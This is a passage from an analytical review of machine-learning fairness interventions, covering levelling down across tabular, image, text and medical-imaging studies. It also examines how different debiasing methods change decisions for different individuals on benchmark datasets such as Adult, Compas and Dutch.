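The lowest-ranked subgroup gained most often, unlike in the theoretical examples, where black women get nothing from parity by sex and parity by race. But how often it gained depended heavily on the intervention. MirrorFair raised the lowest subgroup's selection rate in all 12 tasks. Adversarial debiasing raised it in four tasks and lowered it in three, and helped the third-ranked subgroup more often, raising its rate in six and lowering it in one.

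Results for the second-ranked subgroup varied between interventions and also within a single one. MirrorFair raised the subgroup's selection rate in four tasks and lowered it in five. If the top subgroup has both advantaged traits and the bottom one has neither, the middle subgroups would each have one advantaged and one disadvantaged trait, as white women and black men do. Whether a middle subgroup gains then depends on which of its two traits is more strongly linked to worse outcomes in the data.

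An intervention's results also depend on which subgroups it is given. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) trained models on data with a misleading correlation between an irrelevant attribute and the outcome, then tested them on data without it. The baseline's AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, dropped by 0.10 to 0.25. The remedies tested included resampling and a method that trains for whichever subgroup has the highest loss. On all four datasets, the remedies' effect on performance relative to the baseline depended strongly on how the records were divided into subgroups. A ranking of interventions may therefore partly reflect the choice of subgroups.

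### Applying an intervention to one group only

Since advantaged groups tended to lose, Chen and colleagues tested a variant called MirrorFairU, which keeps the baseline's decisions for the advantaged group and uses MirrorFair's decisions for everyone else. In the earlier college example, this is Route B, in which women gain places and no man loses one.

The advantaged group's selection rate was higher than under ordinary MirrorFair in 19 of the 32 single-attribute tasks and lower in one. The disadvantaged group's rate was about the same, because its members received the same treatment in both versions. Accuracy was better in two tasks, worse in two and not significantly different in 28. Precision was worse in six tasks and better in none.

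The variant scored worse on fairness, with a selection gap significantly larger than MirrorFair's in 16 tasks and smaller in only one, because the advantaged group's selection rate stayed the same instead of falling. Measured by the gap alone, ordinary MirrorFair is the better intervention, even though the variant treats one group better and the other no differently. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that gap measures are inadequate, and their conclusion seems right.

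They also call the variant a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. That claim is too strong, although it holds for group averages and for members of the advantaged group, whose decisions are the same as in the baseline. MirrorFair can take favourable decisions away from some people in the disadvantaged group while giving them to more people in that group, and in two of the 32 tasks it lowered the group's overall selection rate.

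The variant also requires selecting more people. Chen and colleagues report about one extra selection per 100 people compared with MirrorFair. Compared with no intervention, the increase is 3.3 per 100, or 8.1 in the two-attribute tasks. A lender with 10,000 applicants would have to fund 330 more loans, or 810 at the two-attribute rate. If its budget were fixed, it would again have to decide whose loans to cut.

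In the two-attribute tasks, the variant applies MirrorFair only to the two lowest-ranked subgroups. Those subgroups' results matched their results under full MirrorFair in every task, and the top subgroup's selection rate was higher than under full MirrorFair in eight of the 12. But the cutoff between the second and third subgroups is somewhat arbitrary. The second-ranked subgroup had gained from full MirrorFair in four tasks, and it could lose those gains under the variant.

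Chen and colleagues also tested a cruder rule that keeps the advantaged group's decisions and lowers the disadvantaged group's cutoff until the selection rates match. The rule selected more of the disadvantaged group than MirrorFair did in 24 tasks, but they dropped it because it was less accurate, also in 24 tasks. Part of that accuracy loss came from achieving more parity, since the rule aims at full parity and produced a smaller selection gap than MirrorFair in 19 tasks. To tell which method loses less accuracy unnecessarily, one would have to compare them at the same selection rates.

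### Levelling down in images and text

An earlier paper, *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022), tested existing interventions on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces with labels such as "eyeglasses". The protected attribute was whether an annotator had marked the person as male. The interventions included oversampling, adversarial training, fairness penalties and synthetic images. Averaged over 13 labels, every intervention lowered accuracy for both groups. Fairness scores improved because accuracy fell more for the group that the baseline had served better.

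This is worse than ordinary levelling down, because the worse-off group lost as well. Zietlow and colleagues argue that published results had hidden this because papers typically reported only overall accuracy and a fairness gap. When overall accuracy falls and the gap narrows, it can look as if one group gained at another's expense, even though every group did worse.

The contrast with tabular data is smaller than it looks, because the two experiments measured different things. Zietlow and colleagues tracked accuracy, while Chen and colleagues tracked how often each group received the favourable decision, and these can move in opposite directions. In the table above, equalized odds processing lowers the advantaged group's true positive rate by an average of 4.3 points and its false positive rate by 1.1. It raises the disadvantaged group's rates by 2.5 and 5.7 points. If half of each group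 is qualified, accuracy falls by 1.6 points in both groups, but the disadvantaged group's selection rate rises by about four points. One could therefore report the same intervention as a gain for the disadvantaged group, using selection rates, or as levelling down, using accuracy. By the same calculation, reweighing lowers the advantaged group's accuracy by about 0.8 points and raises the disadvantaged group's by about as much, so it shifts benefit from the first group to the second on either measure.

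These are averages over quite different tasks, so the calculation is only an illustration. But levelling down in accuracy does occur in tabular data. In Tomar's audit of census records, setting cutoffs for equalized odds lowered accuracy by a similar amount in every subgroup.

Selection rates are a natural measure for selection decisions, because people usually want the favourable outcome. They would be meaningless for CelebA, where nobody benefits from being classified as wearing glasses and the model can help people only by classifying them correctly.

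Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, extended the question to text and to several protected attributes at once. They compared four interventions with an unconstrained model on CelebA, on detecting hate speech in English tweets, and on predicting a person's anxiety or numeracy from free-text answers. They conclude that most methods level down, but they count an intervention as leveling down if either the best-off or the worst-off subgroup does worse than under the unconstrained model. This loose criterion would include an intervention that helps the worst-off subgroup at the expense of the best-off.

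In their CelebA results, where the task was to detect smiling, the unconstrained model's false positive rates ranged from 8% in the best-off subgroup to 36% in the worst-off. An intervention called INLP, which strips information about protected attributes from the model's internal representation, changed these rates to 9% and 34%. That counts as levelling down by their criterion, though the worst-off subgroup if anything did slightly better. FairGrad, which adjusts group weights during training, is the clear case of levelling down. It raised the rates to 14% and 39%, so both subgroups were worse off, but the measure of inequality still improved because it depends on the ratio between the two subgroups' rates of correct rejection. On the anxiety data, three of the four interventions made both subgroups worse off, but the inequality measure worsened too, so an audit that checked only inequality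 would still have detected a problem.

On CelebA, interventions helped the worst-off group less when there were more protected attributes. With one attribute, every intervention improved that group's result, the best of them by 26 points. With four, only adversarial training improved it, by three points. Maheshwari and colleagues argue that the gains shrink because each extra attribute leaves fewer training examples per subgroup.

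One proposed score is a weighted average of the inequality between the best-off and worst-off subgroups and the absolute performance of the worst-off. The user sets the weights. The suggested weight on the worst-off subgroup's performance is 75% where errors harm some groups more than others, and 25% where the law requires similar outcomes. Few interventions score much better than the unconstrained model.

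### Recent results from medical imaging

Medical images are a useful test because accuracy matters directly to the patient, and newer studies more often report results for the worst-off group. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six strategies on 15 findings in chest X-rays. The strategies did not differ significantly in the spread of AUC between subgroups (p = 0.32), but they did in the AUC of the worst-off subgroup (p = 5 × 10⁻²⁷). That AUC was lowest with one version of the neutralizer, a tool that edits signs of age or sex out of the image.

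*FairLLaVA* (2026) covers models that work with medical images and text together. Without any fairness intervention, several general-purpose and medical models had small gaps between demographic groups on a set of chest X-rays, but their overall performance was well below that of the best model. Reweighting and oversampling narrowed some gaps but left others fairly large or noticeably lowered performance. FairLLaVA's own training method narrowed the gaps while performing about as well as the best existing model, so levelling down isn't inevitable in large models.

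*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) kept most of a chest X-ray network fixed and replaced its final stage with a simpler classifier, which reduced bias and improved overall performance. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, balanced sampling and adversarial debiasing maintained a pneumonia detector's overall performance and reduced the excess of false alarms among women. However, sensitivity, the share of actual pneumonia cases detected, improved more for men, so that gap widened. Which sex benefited more depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case.

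*OxEnsemble* (2025) also reports that a group of models trained jointly for fairness and performance beat earlier methods on two skin-image datasets. Its measure combines fairness with accuracy, so a better score doesn't by itself show that the worst-off patients gained.

### Whether overfitting explains levelling down

Zietlow and colleagues have an explanation for what happened on CelebA. A group's error rate on new data has three parts: noise in the labels (N), systematic error because the model can't fit the pattern (B, for bias in the statistical sense), and error that arises because the model depends on the particular sample it learned from (V, for variance). For groups 1 and 2, the gap in error rates is

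gap = |(N₁ + B₁ + V₁) − (N₂ + B₂ + V₂)|

With a simple model on tabular data, N and B dominate. Both appear in the training data, so an intervention that balances errors there has something real to work on. A large image network can fit its training images almost perfectly, which makes B close to zero. N vanishes too, because the dataset has only one label per image and so contains no disagreement. What remains is

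gap ≈ |V₁ − V₂|

and V only shows up on images that the model hasn't seen. On the training data there are no errors in either group, so equal opportunity and equalized odds already hold. An intervention that works only with the training data then has nothing to correct. It can still disturb the learning, for example by adding noise to it, and a disturbance can close the gap, since a model that decides at random satisfies both criteria perfectly.

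If this is right, the remedy is to generalise better, especially for the worst-off group. Zietlow and colleagues used an image generator to blend similar faces with the same label into new training images. An adaptive version checks which group is doing worst on held-out data and makes more images for that group. With 10,000 real training images, the adaptive version slightly raised both overall accuracy, from 89.41% to 89.57%, and the worse-off group's accuracy, from 85.68% to 85.93%. But the equal opportunity gap grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so the change would have counted as a failure in a conventional audit.

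The trade-off returned with four groups, defined by both sex and true label. With 160,000 training images, accuracy in the worst group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, and overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

Chen and colleagues checked the overfitting explanation against their tabular results. The models had an average training error of 9% after the interventions, so they hadn't fitted the data perfectly. The changes in selection rates looked the same on the training data as on the test data. Disadvantaged groups gained in 169 of 256 cases and lost in 12, while advantaged groups lost in 144 and gained in 22. The overfitting explanation predicts both results for simple models, but they are weak evidence for it because image and tabular experiments differ in many other ways, including the fairness targets and the measures. A better test would be to take one dataset, vary only the size of the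 model, and see whether transfer turns into levelling down as training error approaches zero.

Other evidence suggests that overfitting is at most a partial explanation. Maheshwari and colleagues left unchanged the large networks that turned images and text into numbers. They trained only a small network on top, with a standard safeguard against overfitting, and still found some levelling down. This weakens the link to model size, but it doesn't rule out overfitting, because a small network can overfit too, particularly with few examples per subgroup.

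Levelling down can also happen without any learning from data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a platform that must show an important advert, such as a job advert, equally often to two groups. When competition between advertisers was strong, the cheapest way for the platform to comply was to show the advert less to the better-off group, and nobody gained. Requiring the platform to keep the total number of showings constant prevented this and moved the cost onto the platform. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) treats levelling down as a practical risk for real adverts. Equalized odds can also lower accuracy for a well-predicted group even when the model is fully known, as it did for the men in the college example.

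The right remedy depends on the cause. More data for the worst-off group helps with overfitting but doesn't change a platform's incentives. Setting a minimum for the total is a better way to address those.

Zietlow and colleagues limit their argument to fairness criteria that a perfect classifier would satisfy. Demographic parity is not one of them, so a model that fits its training data perfectly may still have a gap between groups for a parity intervention to correct.

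### The argument over levelling down

In 2023 Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell made the general case against levelling down that *OxEnsemble* applies to medicine. Suppose a model misses 10% of cancers in one group and 20% in another. Missing 20% in both would close the gap, but it would kill patients without helping anyone. The change would still score as an improvement on measures of the gap. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down might sometimes be justified, but found that researchers in fair machine learning did not measure and report what was needed to justify it. They propose minimum rates instead, which require a system to keep harm to every group below an acceptable limit. The minimum selection rate in the college example is a rule of this kind.

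Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, goes further and argues that indirect discrimination by an algorithm is wrong because it causes harm, not because it fails to achieve parity. Thomsen argues that parity in favourable decisions, in accuracy and in the balance between types of error each faces its own levelling-down objection. How much harm the discrimination causes depends on the decision and on how vulnerable the people are, which explains why a missed cancer and a missed sales call shouldn't count alike. On this view, auditors have a harder task, because they must estimate harms and can't simply compare rates.

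Defenders of equality usually reply that equality is one value among several. They can think that removing the inequality between two groups is good in one respect, but that the loss to the better-off group outweighs it. The lender in the first example approves 60% of men and 40% of women. If the value of an outcome is the sum of the two approval rates minus w times the gap between them, this baseline is worth 100 − 20w, and the stricter model, which approves 40% of each group, is worth 80. Levelling down then counts as an improvement only if w is greater than 1.

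So the reply works, but it limits how much equality can matter. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues more generally that, on a certain way of measuring how bad inequality is, the objection still keeps the weight of inequality to a minimum. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) finds that the standard reply does not adequately answer the charge that egalitarians must sometimes recommend levelling down. The problem is practical for anyone who trains a model with a fairness penalty. If the penalty's weight λ, which plays much the same role as w, is high enough, the best model by the formula may be one that leaves both groups worse off.

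Another reply is that a hospital or public authority has a duty not to run a system that serves one group of people worse than another, even if equality does not make outcomes better. Someone who holds this view can admit that levelling down benefits nobody and still think it was wrong to use the unequal system. This duty may be a good reason to switch a system off, but it is less clearly a reason to make the system worse and leave it running, especially if one could improve it instead.

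Taking something from the better-off group sometimes does help the other group. If men and women compete for the same jobs and a certificate gives its holder an edge, giving certificates to fewer men improves women's chances, even if no more women get them. But one patient's correct diagnosis takes nothing from another patient, so the objection is strongest in medicine and weaker for goods whose value depends on who else has them.

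Minimum rates also have problems, and the choice of rate matters most. Zietlow and colleagues warn that a minimum true positive rate is easy to game, because a model that approves everyone has a true positive rate of 100%. They recommend using the accuracy of the worst-off group instead. But if only 10% of a group is qualified, a model that refuses every member is 90% accurate for that group. Their own method had a milder version of this problem, raising the worst-off group's accuracy while lowering true positive rates. Setting a minimum for one rate tends to make another worse, so a lender or hospital would need minimums for at least two.

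### What the benchmark datasets leave out

Much of this evidence comes from a few old and heavily reused datasets. Chen and colleagues tested four types of model on a total of 32 tasks, but the tasks were built from only five datasets, so their results are not independent. An oddity in the Adult data, which come from the 1994 American census, would turn up in eight of the tasks. Statistical significance across 20 random splits means that a result would probably recur on another split of the same records, but it does not show whether the result would hold in another country or a later year.

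The results also depend on the outcome labels. A "qualified" person is someone whom the data record as qualified, and if the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the Compas defendants who count as false positives may have behaved no differently from others. The experiments can't distinguish an intervention that rewards unqualified people from one that corrects a biased record. The problem is worse in credit data, because applicants who were refused a loan have no repayment outcome.

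Small samples also limit the subgroup results. The German dataset has 1,000 borrowers, so each test set has 300, and the four subgroups average 75 each. In a subgroup of that size, changing one decision moves the selection rate by more than a percentage point. The group categories are also crude. Maheshwari and colleagues note that common datasets record race and gender as binary features, which leaves out people of mixed heritage and people who are neither men nor women.

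These datasets also don't capture the effects of decisions, such as applicants giving up after a refusal, lenders raising interest rates to cover defaults, or colleges running out of places.

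## Whether different methods change decisions for the same people

Two interventions can raise women's selection rate by the same amount and still select different women. Krco and colleagues compared each person's decision under several fairer models with their decision under a baseline model. On all five datasets, fewer than 9% of the people whose decision changed under at least one method had it changed under all of them.

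Chen and colleagues also used three of the datasets, Adult, Bank and Compas, in their experiments. The other two are Dutch, which is used to predict from census records who has a prestigious occupation, and Credit, which is used to predict which credit card customers will default. The protected attribute was sex in Adult, Dutch and Credit, race in Compas, and age in Bank, with people aged 33 to 60 as the advantaged group. The baseline was a neural network trained on half of each dataset.

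Krco and colleagues compared five interventions aimed at demographic parity, including adversarial debiasing. Learning fair representations (LFR) is a pre-processing method that replaces each record with a version that hides group membership but keeps what helps prediction. Exponentiated gradient reduction (EGR) retrains a classifier many times with different weights on the records, then makes each decision with one of the resulting classifiers, picked at random. Reject option classification starts from the baseline's decisions and overrides the ones near the cutoff, in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the advantaged one. Threshold optimisation sets a separate cutoff for each group. Krco and colleagues also compared versions of adversarial debiasing, EGR and threshold optimisation aimed at equalized odds.

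Settings were chosen to give the methods similar accuracy and fairness where possible. On the Adult dataset, the baseline was 84.5% accurate, and women's selection rate was 36% of men's. LFR, adversarial debiasing and the reject option raised that ratio to between 90% and 93%, with accuracies of about 82% to 83%. A developer would have little reason to prefer any one of the three by the usual measures.

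### Five questions about each intervention

Krco and colleagues propose a framework called FRAME (FaiRness Arbitrariness and Multiplicity Evaluation), which consists of five questions: how many people the intervention affects, whether they gain or lose, what happens to selection rates, who the affected people are, and which subgroups the new model still treats unequally. An auditor needs only the applicants' records and the two models' decisions, so the models can stay secret. The questions have no correct answers, and Krco and colleagues don't intend them as a benchmark.

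For the parity methods, the table shows the percentage of people whose decision changed, averaged over ten training runs. The number after the slash is the percentage whose decision changed in all ten.

| | LFR | Adversarial | EGR | Reject option | Threshold optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11.66 / 2.40 | 11.55 / 4.15 | 18.89 / 0.06 | 11.17 / 11.17 | 8.57 / 8.49 |
| Bank | 8.77 / 7.28 | 8.20 / 1.18 | 9.37 / 0.16 | 1.65 / 1.65 | 3.79 / 2.72 |
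| Compas | 24.51 / 3.25 | 16.54 / 1.51 | 31.12 / 29.70 | 13.64 / 13.64 | 15.98 / 13.52 |
| Credit | 6.74 / 4.21 | 7.43 / 3.10 | 18.41 / 0.03 | 0.42 / 0.42 | 1.03 / 0.64 |
| Dutch | 25.75 / 4.57 | 20.71 / 12.96 | 27.35 / 0.01 | 47.66 / 47.66 | 18.20 / 17.32 |

The two post-processing methods, on the right, usually changed the fewest decisions. This is unsurprising, since they adjust the baseline's outputs while the other three methods train a new model.

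Some changes worked against parity by taking a favourable decision from a woman or giving one to a man. On the Adult dataset, these made up about 15% of LFR's changes and 37% of EGR's. Krco and colleagues suggest that many are side effects of larger changes that keep the model accurate.

The selection rates differ most clearly. The next table gives them, in percent, for the three parity methods whose rates Krco and colleagues report.

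| | Baseline | LFR | Adversarial | Reject option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men | 27.89 | 17.43 | 14.48 | 9.32 |
| Adult, women | 8.77 | 17.87 | 14.12 | 8.77 |
| Dutch, men | 65.26 | 42.87 | 38.45 | 30.74 |
| Dutch, women | 29.79 | 43.52 | 36.70 | 29.79 |
| Compas, white | 74.33 | 54.54 | 60.79 | 41.85 |
| Compas, black | 39.73 | 60.32 | 56.72 | 39.73 |

Among 1,000 women and 1,000 men from the Adult dataset, LFR would give the favourable prediction to a net 91 more women and a net 105 fewer men. The reject option would take it from 186 men and give it to no additional women, which is pure levelling down. An employer who used the reject option to fill posts would hire fewer than half as many people as before.

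Methods that aimed for equalized odds differed just as much in how they treated each group. On the Dutch dataset, the baseline's false positive rate was 32% for men and 7% for women. Adversarial debiasing brought the rates to 30% and 28%, mostly by raising the women's, while threshold optimisation lowered both to 10%. Men's and women's true positive rates also ended up nearly equal, at about 80% with adversarial debiasing and 68% with threshold optimisation. The baseline's rate for women was 75%, so qualified women did better with adversarial debiasing and worse with threshold optimisation. However, threshold optimisation was more accurate overall (79.6%) than adversarial debiasing (74.0%).

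### Who the affected people were

To describe the people whose decisions changed, Krco and colleagues compared methods in pairs and excluded anyone whose decision both methods had changed. They then used partial least squares discriminant analysis to find the combinations of features that best separated the people affected by only one method from those affected by only the other.

In the Adult data, the women whose decisions LFR changed differed from those whose decisions adversarial debiasing changed mainly in marital status, relationship status and education. The features predicted well which method had changed a woman's decision, with an AUC of 0.95. Among men, LFR changed decisions for more people from outside the United States and more people with large capital gains than the reject option did (AUC 0.91).

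These figures exaggerate the difference between methods, because the analysis leaves out the people the methods had in common. The traits are also unstable. In slides from November 2023, Thibault Laugel, a co-author of the study, described the people LFR affected as "married & educated" and those adversarial debiasing affected as "single". But when Krco and colleagues retrained the methods and repeated the analysis, they found no consistent features. So a developer can't choose adversarial debiasing on the grounds that it helps single women, because the next training run may help other people.

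Krco and colleagues divided the Adult data into ten age bands and compared men's and women's selection rates within each. Under most of the parity methods, the lower rate was more than 90% of the higher one overall, but less than half of it in the two youngest bands, which cover people under about 26. The reject option did slightly better.

Few people that young earn over $50,000, and ratios are unstable when rates are low. If a model selected 1% of young men and 0.4% of young women, the ratio would be 40%, but the gap would be only 0.6 percentage points. The finding is still a reason not to assume that parity for women as a whole means parity for young women. A lender would need both the ratio and the number of people involved to judge how serious the failure is.

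### The same method trained ten times

Repeated runs of the same method can also change different decisions. Adversarial debiasing changed 11.55% of the decisions in the Adult dataset in an average run, but only 4.15% of the decisions changed in every run. For LFR, the figures were 11.66% and 2.40%. The reject option is deterministic and always started from the same baseline, so it changed the same decisions each time.

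Requiring a decision to change in all ten runs is a strict test. If each person in a fixed set had a 90% chance of a changed decision in any one run, only 35% of the set would have a changed decision in all ten (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35). Adversarial debiasing comes close to this, with 4.15/11.55 = 36%. Under that assumption, the overlap between any two runs would still be about 82%. But the same two figures could arise if 4.15% of people changed every time and the rest of each changed set were drawn at random from everyone else. The overlap between two runs would then be about 26%. Publishing the average overlap between pairs of runs would show which case is closer to the truth.

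For EGR, almost nobody's decision changed in every run, which fits with its random choice of classifier. The parity version on Compas is an unexplained exception. It changed 31.12% of decisions on average, and the same 29.70% changed in every run. The equalized odds version changed a similar share on average (29.92%), but 0.07% changed in every run.

On the Adult dataset, threshold optimisation was very stable when it aimed at parity but less stable when it aimed at equalized odds. With equalized odds, it changed 4.61% of decisions in an average run, but only 1.56% of decisions changed in every run. Equalized odds may require choosing at random between two cutoffs, which would explain why it was less stable.

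### How to read an overlap below 9%

The changed sets differ in size, which limits how far they can overlap. At most, everyone in the smallest set belongs to all the others, and the combined set can't be smaller than the largest one, so

overlap ≤ smallest changed set / largest changed set

On Credit, the reject option changed 0.42% of decisions and EGR changed 18.41%. Even if EGR changed every decision that the reject option changed, the overlap would be only 0.42/18.41 = 2.3%. The reported overlap of under 2% for the parity methods on Credit is therefore almost uninformative. A low overlap is more informative on Bank, where the maximum is 18%, and on Adult, where it is about 45%.

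The 2.3% ceiling is itself doubtful, because it depends on the reject option having changed only 0.42% of decisions. Krco and colleagues report that on Credit, the reject option lowered men's selection rate from 17.26% to 11.74% and women's from 14.80% to 11.60%, so at least 3.2% of decisions must have changed. Threshold optimisation would then have changed the fewest decisions, at 1.03%, and the ceiling would rise to 5.6%, which is still low enough to explain most of the result.

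If two methods each changed a random 11% of decisions, about 1.2% of people would have their decisions changed by both and 20.8% by at least one, for an overlap of 5.8%. With four such methods, the expected overlap falls to about 0.04%. For five random methods that change as many decisions as those in the Adult row, it is 0.005%. An overlap of a few percent between five methods is therefore low, but far higher than chance would produce.

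Krco and colleagues found, however, that most methods mainly changed the decisions the baseline was least confident about, rather than choosing from the whole population. Suppose each method picks its 11% at random from the 22% of people nearest the cutoff. Two methods would then overlap by 33%, four by 6.7% and five by 3.2%. So an overlap of a few percent might mean only that the methods choose from the same borderline cases, without favoring the same people among them.

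Differences in selection rates also lower the overlap. Suppose LFR, adversarial debiasing and the reject option had kept the baseline's ranking within each sex on Adult and differed only in their selection rates. The other two would also drop every man LFR dropped, while the reject option would change no decisions about women. About two thirds of the people in Adult are men, so the overlap would be 45%. Threshold optimisation's 8.57% corresponds to a shared selection rate of about 21%, and adding this method would lower the overlap to 26%. If EGR then left out half the people affected by all four other methods, the overlap would be at most 12%.

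Not all the methods kept the ranking, as LFR's changes against parity show. But the calculation suggests that much of the disagreement on Adult could come from the choice of selection rate and one noisy method. Krco and colleagues report the overlap for all methods together, not for each pair. Pairwise figures for methods with the same selection rates would show how much disagreement about individuals remains.

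This affects their main argument, that choosing blindly between models with similar scores makes it arbitrary who is affected. A man who loses a favourable decision because a developer happened to pick the reject option has no good explanation for why he was affected, but if the developer picked it to limit the number of loans, there is at least a reason that people can dispute. Their argument is strongest when two models have the same selection rates but affect different people, or when retraining one model changes who is affected.

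### What the experiment leaves uncertain

The most important missing comparison is with a retrained baseline. Training the baseline again from a different random start would change some decisions without any fairness goal, and Krco and colleagues don't report how many. LFR and adversarial debiasing both train new networks, so the decisions they change include some of this ordinary variation. Post-processing methods such as threshold optimisation avoid it by starting from the original baseline. On Credit, adversarial debiasing changed 7.43% of decisions and threshold optimisation changed 1.03%, but without a retrained baseline, one can't tell how much of the 6.4-point difference comes from the fairness goal.

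The methods are also only loosely matched. EGR was the least accurate parity method on every dataset, and on Compas it was more than ten points less accurate than adversarial debiasing. A less accurate model tends to change more decisions, which enlarges the union and lowers the overlap. Low accuracy isn't inherent in EGR, which reached 84.6% on Adult, ahead of both LFR and the reject option, when Krco and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees as the baseline. Krco and colleagues give no accuracy or parity scores for the parity version of threshold optimisation, and on Bank its equalized odds version did not narrow the combined gap in true and false positive rates.

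Some of the published numbers can't be right. On the Dutch dataset, the reject option reportedly changed 47.66% of decisions. The baseline was 82.94% accurate, so it was wrong about 17.06% of people. Even if the reject option corrected all of those errors, its remaining changes would make correct decisions wrong for 30.60% of people. Accuracy could then be at most 69.4%, but Krco and colleagues report 74.94%. If half the people in the data are men, the fall in men's selection rate suggests that the reject option actually changed about 17% of decisions.

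A more basic problem is that Krco and colleagues probably treated default as the favourable outcome in the Credit data, although they list "no default". The baseline's accuracy and error rates imply that only about 22% of customers belong to the favourable class, which would mean that 78% defaulted if the listed label were correct. If the favourable class was instead default, the baseline predicted default more often for men, so it treated men, the group labelled as advantaged, worse than women. Swapping the labels leaves the overlap unchanged but reverses every statement about who gained. It also makes EGR's accuracy of 72.8% look poor, since a model that predicted "no default" for everybody would be right 78% of the time.

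The reject option results are also odd. The method usually moves borderline members of the disadvantaged group up and borderline members of the advantaged group down. Here, the disadvantaged group's selection rate is identical to the baseline's on Adult, Dutch, Compas and Bank, so the method seems to have worked in one direction only. The levelling down on Adult may therefore come from this particular implementation. These problems make the exact overlap figures hard to rely on, but LFR and adversarial debiasing alone are enough to show that methods with similar scores can have very different selection rates.

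### Methods that try to change fewer decisions

Two later papers address how to reduce bias while changing as few decisions as possible. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) introduces a method that changed fewer predictions than existing methods on two datasets, with competitive accuracy and fairness. Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025) develop the idea further in *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*. Limiting changes can matter to a bank that has paid experts to validate its existing model, because those experts haven't checked the changed decisions.

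The COMMOD method multiplies the baseline's score by a factor that depends on the applicant's record. The cutoff is zero, so a decision changes only if the factor is negative. Training combines adversarial debiasing with a penalty for factors far from 1.

Di Gennaro and colleagues sorted models into four bands by fairness and, within each band, compared how many decisions models of similar accuracy changed. This matched the models more closely than the 2023 experiment did. On Compas and on law school records, COMMOD changed fewer decisions than adversarial debiasing and two post-processing methods. The advantage was small in the least fair band, where every model stayed close to the baseline. In one Compas example, COMMOD raised the selection ratio between racial groups from 60% to 78% by changing 8% of decisions, while accuracy fell from 66% to 62%. A small decision tree was also better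 at predicting which people's decisions would change under COMMOD than under the other methods tested. In the Compas example, older defendants were more likely to have their decisions changed.

However, aiming for the fewest changes isn't neutral between groups. Di Gennaro and colleagues prove that, for a given number of changes, changing decisions in only one group gives the highest selection ratio, as in the example where the college reaches parity just by adding women. Full parity takes the fewest changes when they are all made in the smaller group. If that is the advantaged group, this means levelling down, or selecting fewer of its members without selecting any more from the other group. COMMOD also weighs accuracy, so it won't necessarily go that far, but a developer who uses it should still check which group's decisions change.

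Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, also found that a fairness target changed a larger share of decisions about the smaller group. On the German dataset, they considered every possible set of decisions within 0.4 points of the best achievable accuracy. A random choice from these changed 6.2% of the decisions about women and 5.1% of those about men. The choice that eliminated the selection gap changed 11.6% of the decisions about women and 3.3% of those about men. Women are the smaller group in these data, so each changed decision moves their selection rate further. A fairness target thus affects whose decisions change, beyond what chance would do.

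On the Adult dataset, Dai and colleagues found that choosing at random among sets of decisions within two points of the best accuracy changed about 7% of decisions. The interventions Krco and colleagues tested on the same data mostly changed 9% to 12% and lowered accuracy by one to three points. The comparison is rough because Dai and colleagues include sets of decisions that no learning algorithm would produce, but it suggests that ordinary variation between equally good models could account for a large share of the decisions an intervention changes.

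### Real records and a better control

Methods also change very different numbers of predictions outside the benchmark datasets. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) applied six post-processing methods to a model that predicts which students at an Ontario college will finish their programmes. When the methods targeted the gap between domestic and international students, they changed between 0 and 15,485 of the 42,138 predictions. One method changed 76. Even if the method that changed the most predictions also changed all 76 of these, the overlap between the two would be only 0.5%. The methods also produced very different fairness scores, so an overlap figure would mostly reflect how strongly each one altered the predictions.

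The reject option, one of the six, widened or narrowed the gap depending on which group was labelled as disadvantaged. In their version, McConvey and colleagues gave that label to the smallest group, international students, whom the model already predicted to succeed more often, and the gap widened. When they instead labelled the group with the lower rate of favourable predictions as disadvantaged, the gap narrowed from 16.1 points to 8.6.

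Both versions override predictions with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, but for each group they change opposite halves of that band. The first gives unfavorable predictions to domestic students just above the cutoff of about 0.5 and favorable ones to international students just below it. The second gives favorable predictions to domestic students just below the cutoff and unfavorable ones to international students just above it. No student's prediction changes under both versions, even though they use the same algorithm, scores and band. The lack of overlap here comes from a decision about whom to help, which the college can examine and correct.

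*Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026), a study of computer arithmetic, shows what a proper control for chance might look like. Zhang and Chu kept a trained language model, the records and the cutoff fixed, and changed only how precisely the processor multiplied numbers. Switching from high-precision arithmetic to the faster setting changed 41 of the model's 204,204 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another. About 22 decisions changed on both processors, or 38% of those that changed on either. Zhang and Chu compared this overlap with the overlap expected by chance and found that the excess came from one of the four tasks, mortgage lending.

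The numbers are tiny and don't involve fairness interventions, but the same design would be easy to apply to interventions. A researcher could retrain the baseline several times, measure the overlap between the sets of people whose decisions change, and then check whether the sets from two different interventions overlap more than the sets from two reruns.

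## Reordering within groups and the role of chance

Methods can also give different results because they rank the members of a group differently. Goethals and colleagues measured how much common methods change the baseline's ranking. They trained a neural network on each of five datasets: Adult, Compas, Dutch, records of American law students used to predict who will pass the bar exam, and records of 649 Portuguese pupils used to predict who will score above average in mathematics. They then applied seven interventions at their default settings and compared the new scores with the baseline's.

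Three of the seven are post-processing methods, which do not change the scores. The other four produce new scores. Two of those four, LFR and adversarial debiasing, were also in the experiment by Krco and colleagues. Of the remaining two, the disparate impact remover edits the features so that group membership is harder to infer from them, and the meta fair classifier trains a model for whichever fairness measure the user picks.

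The comparison uses Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of people:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

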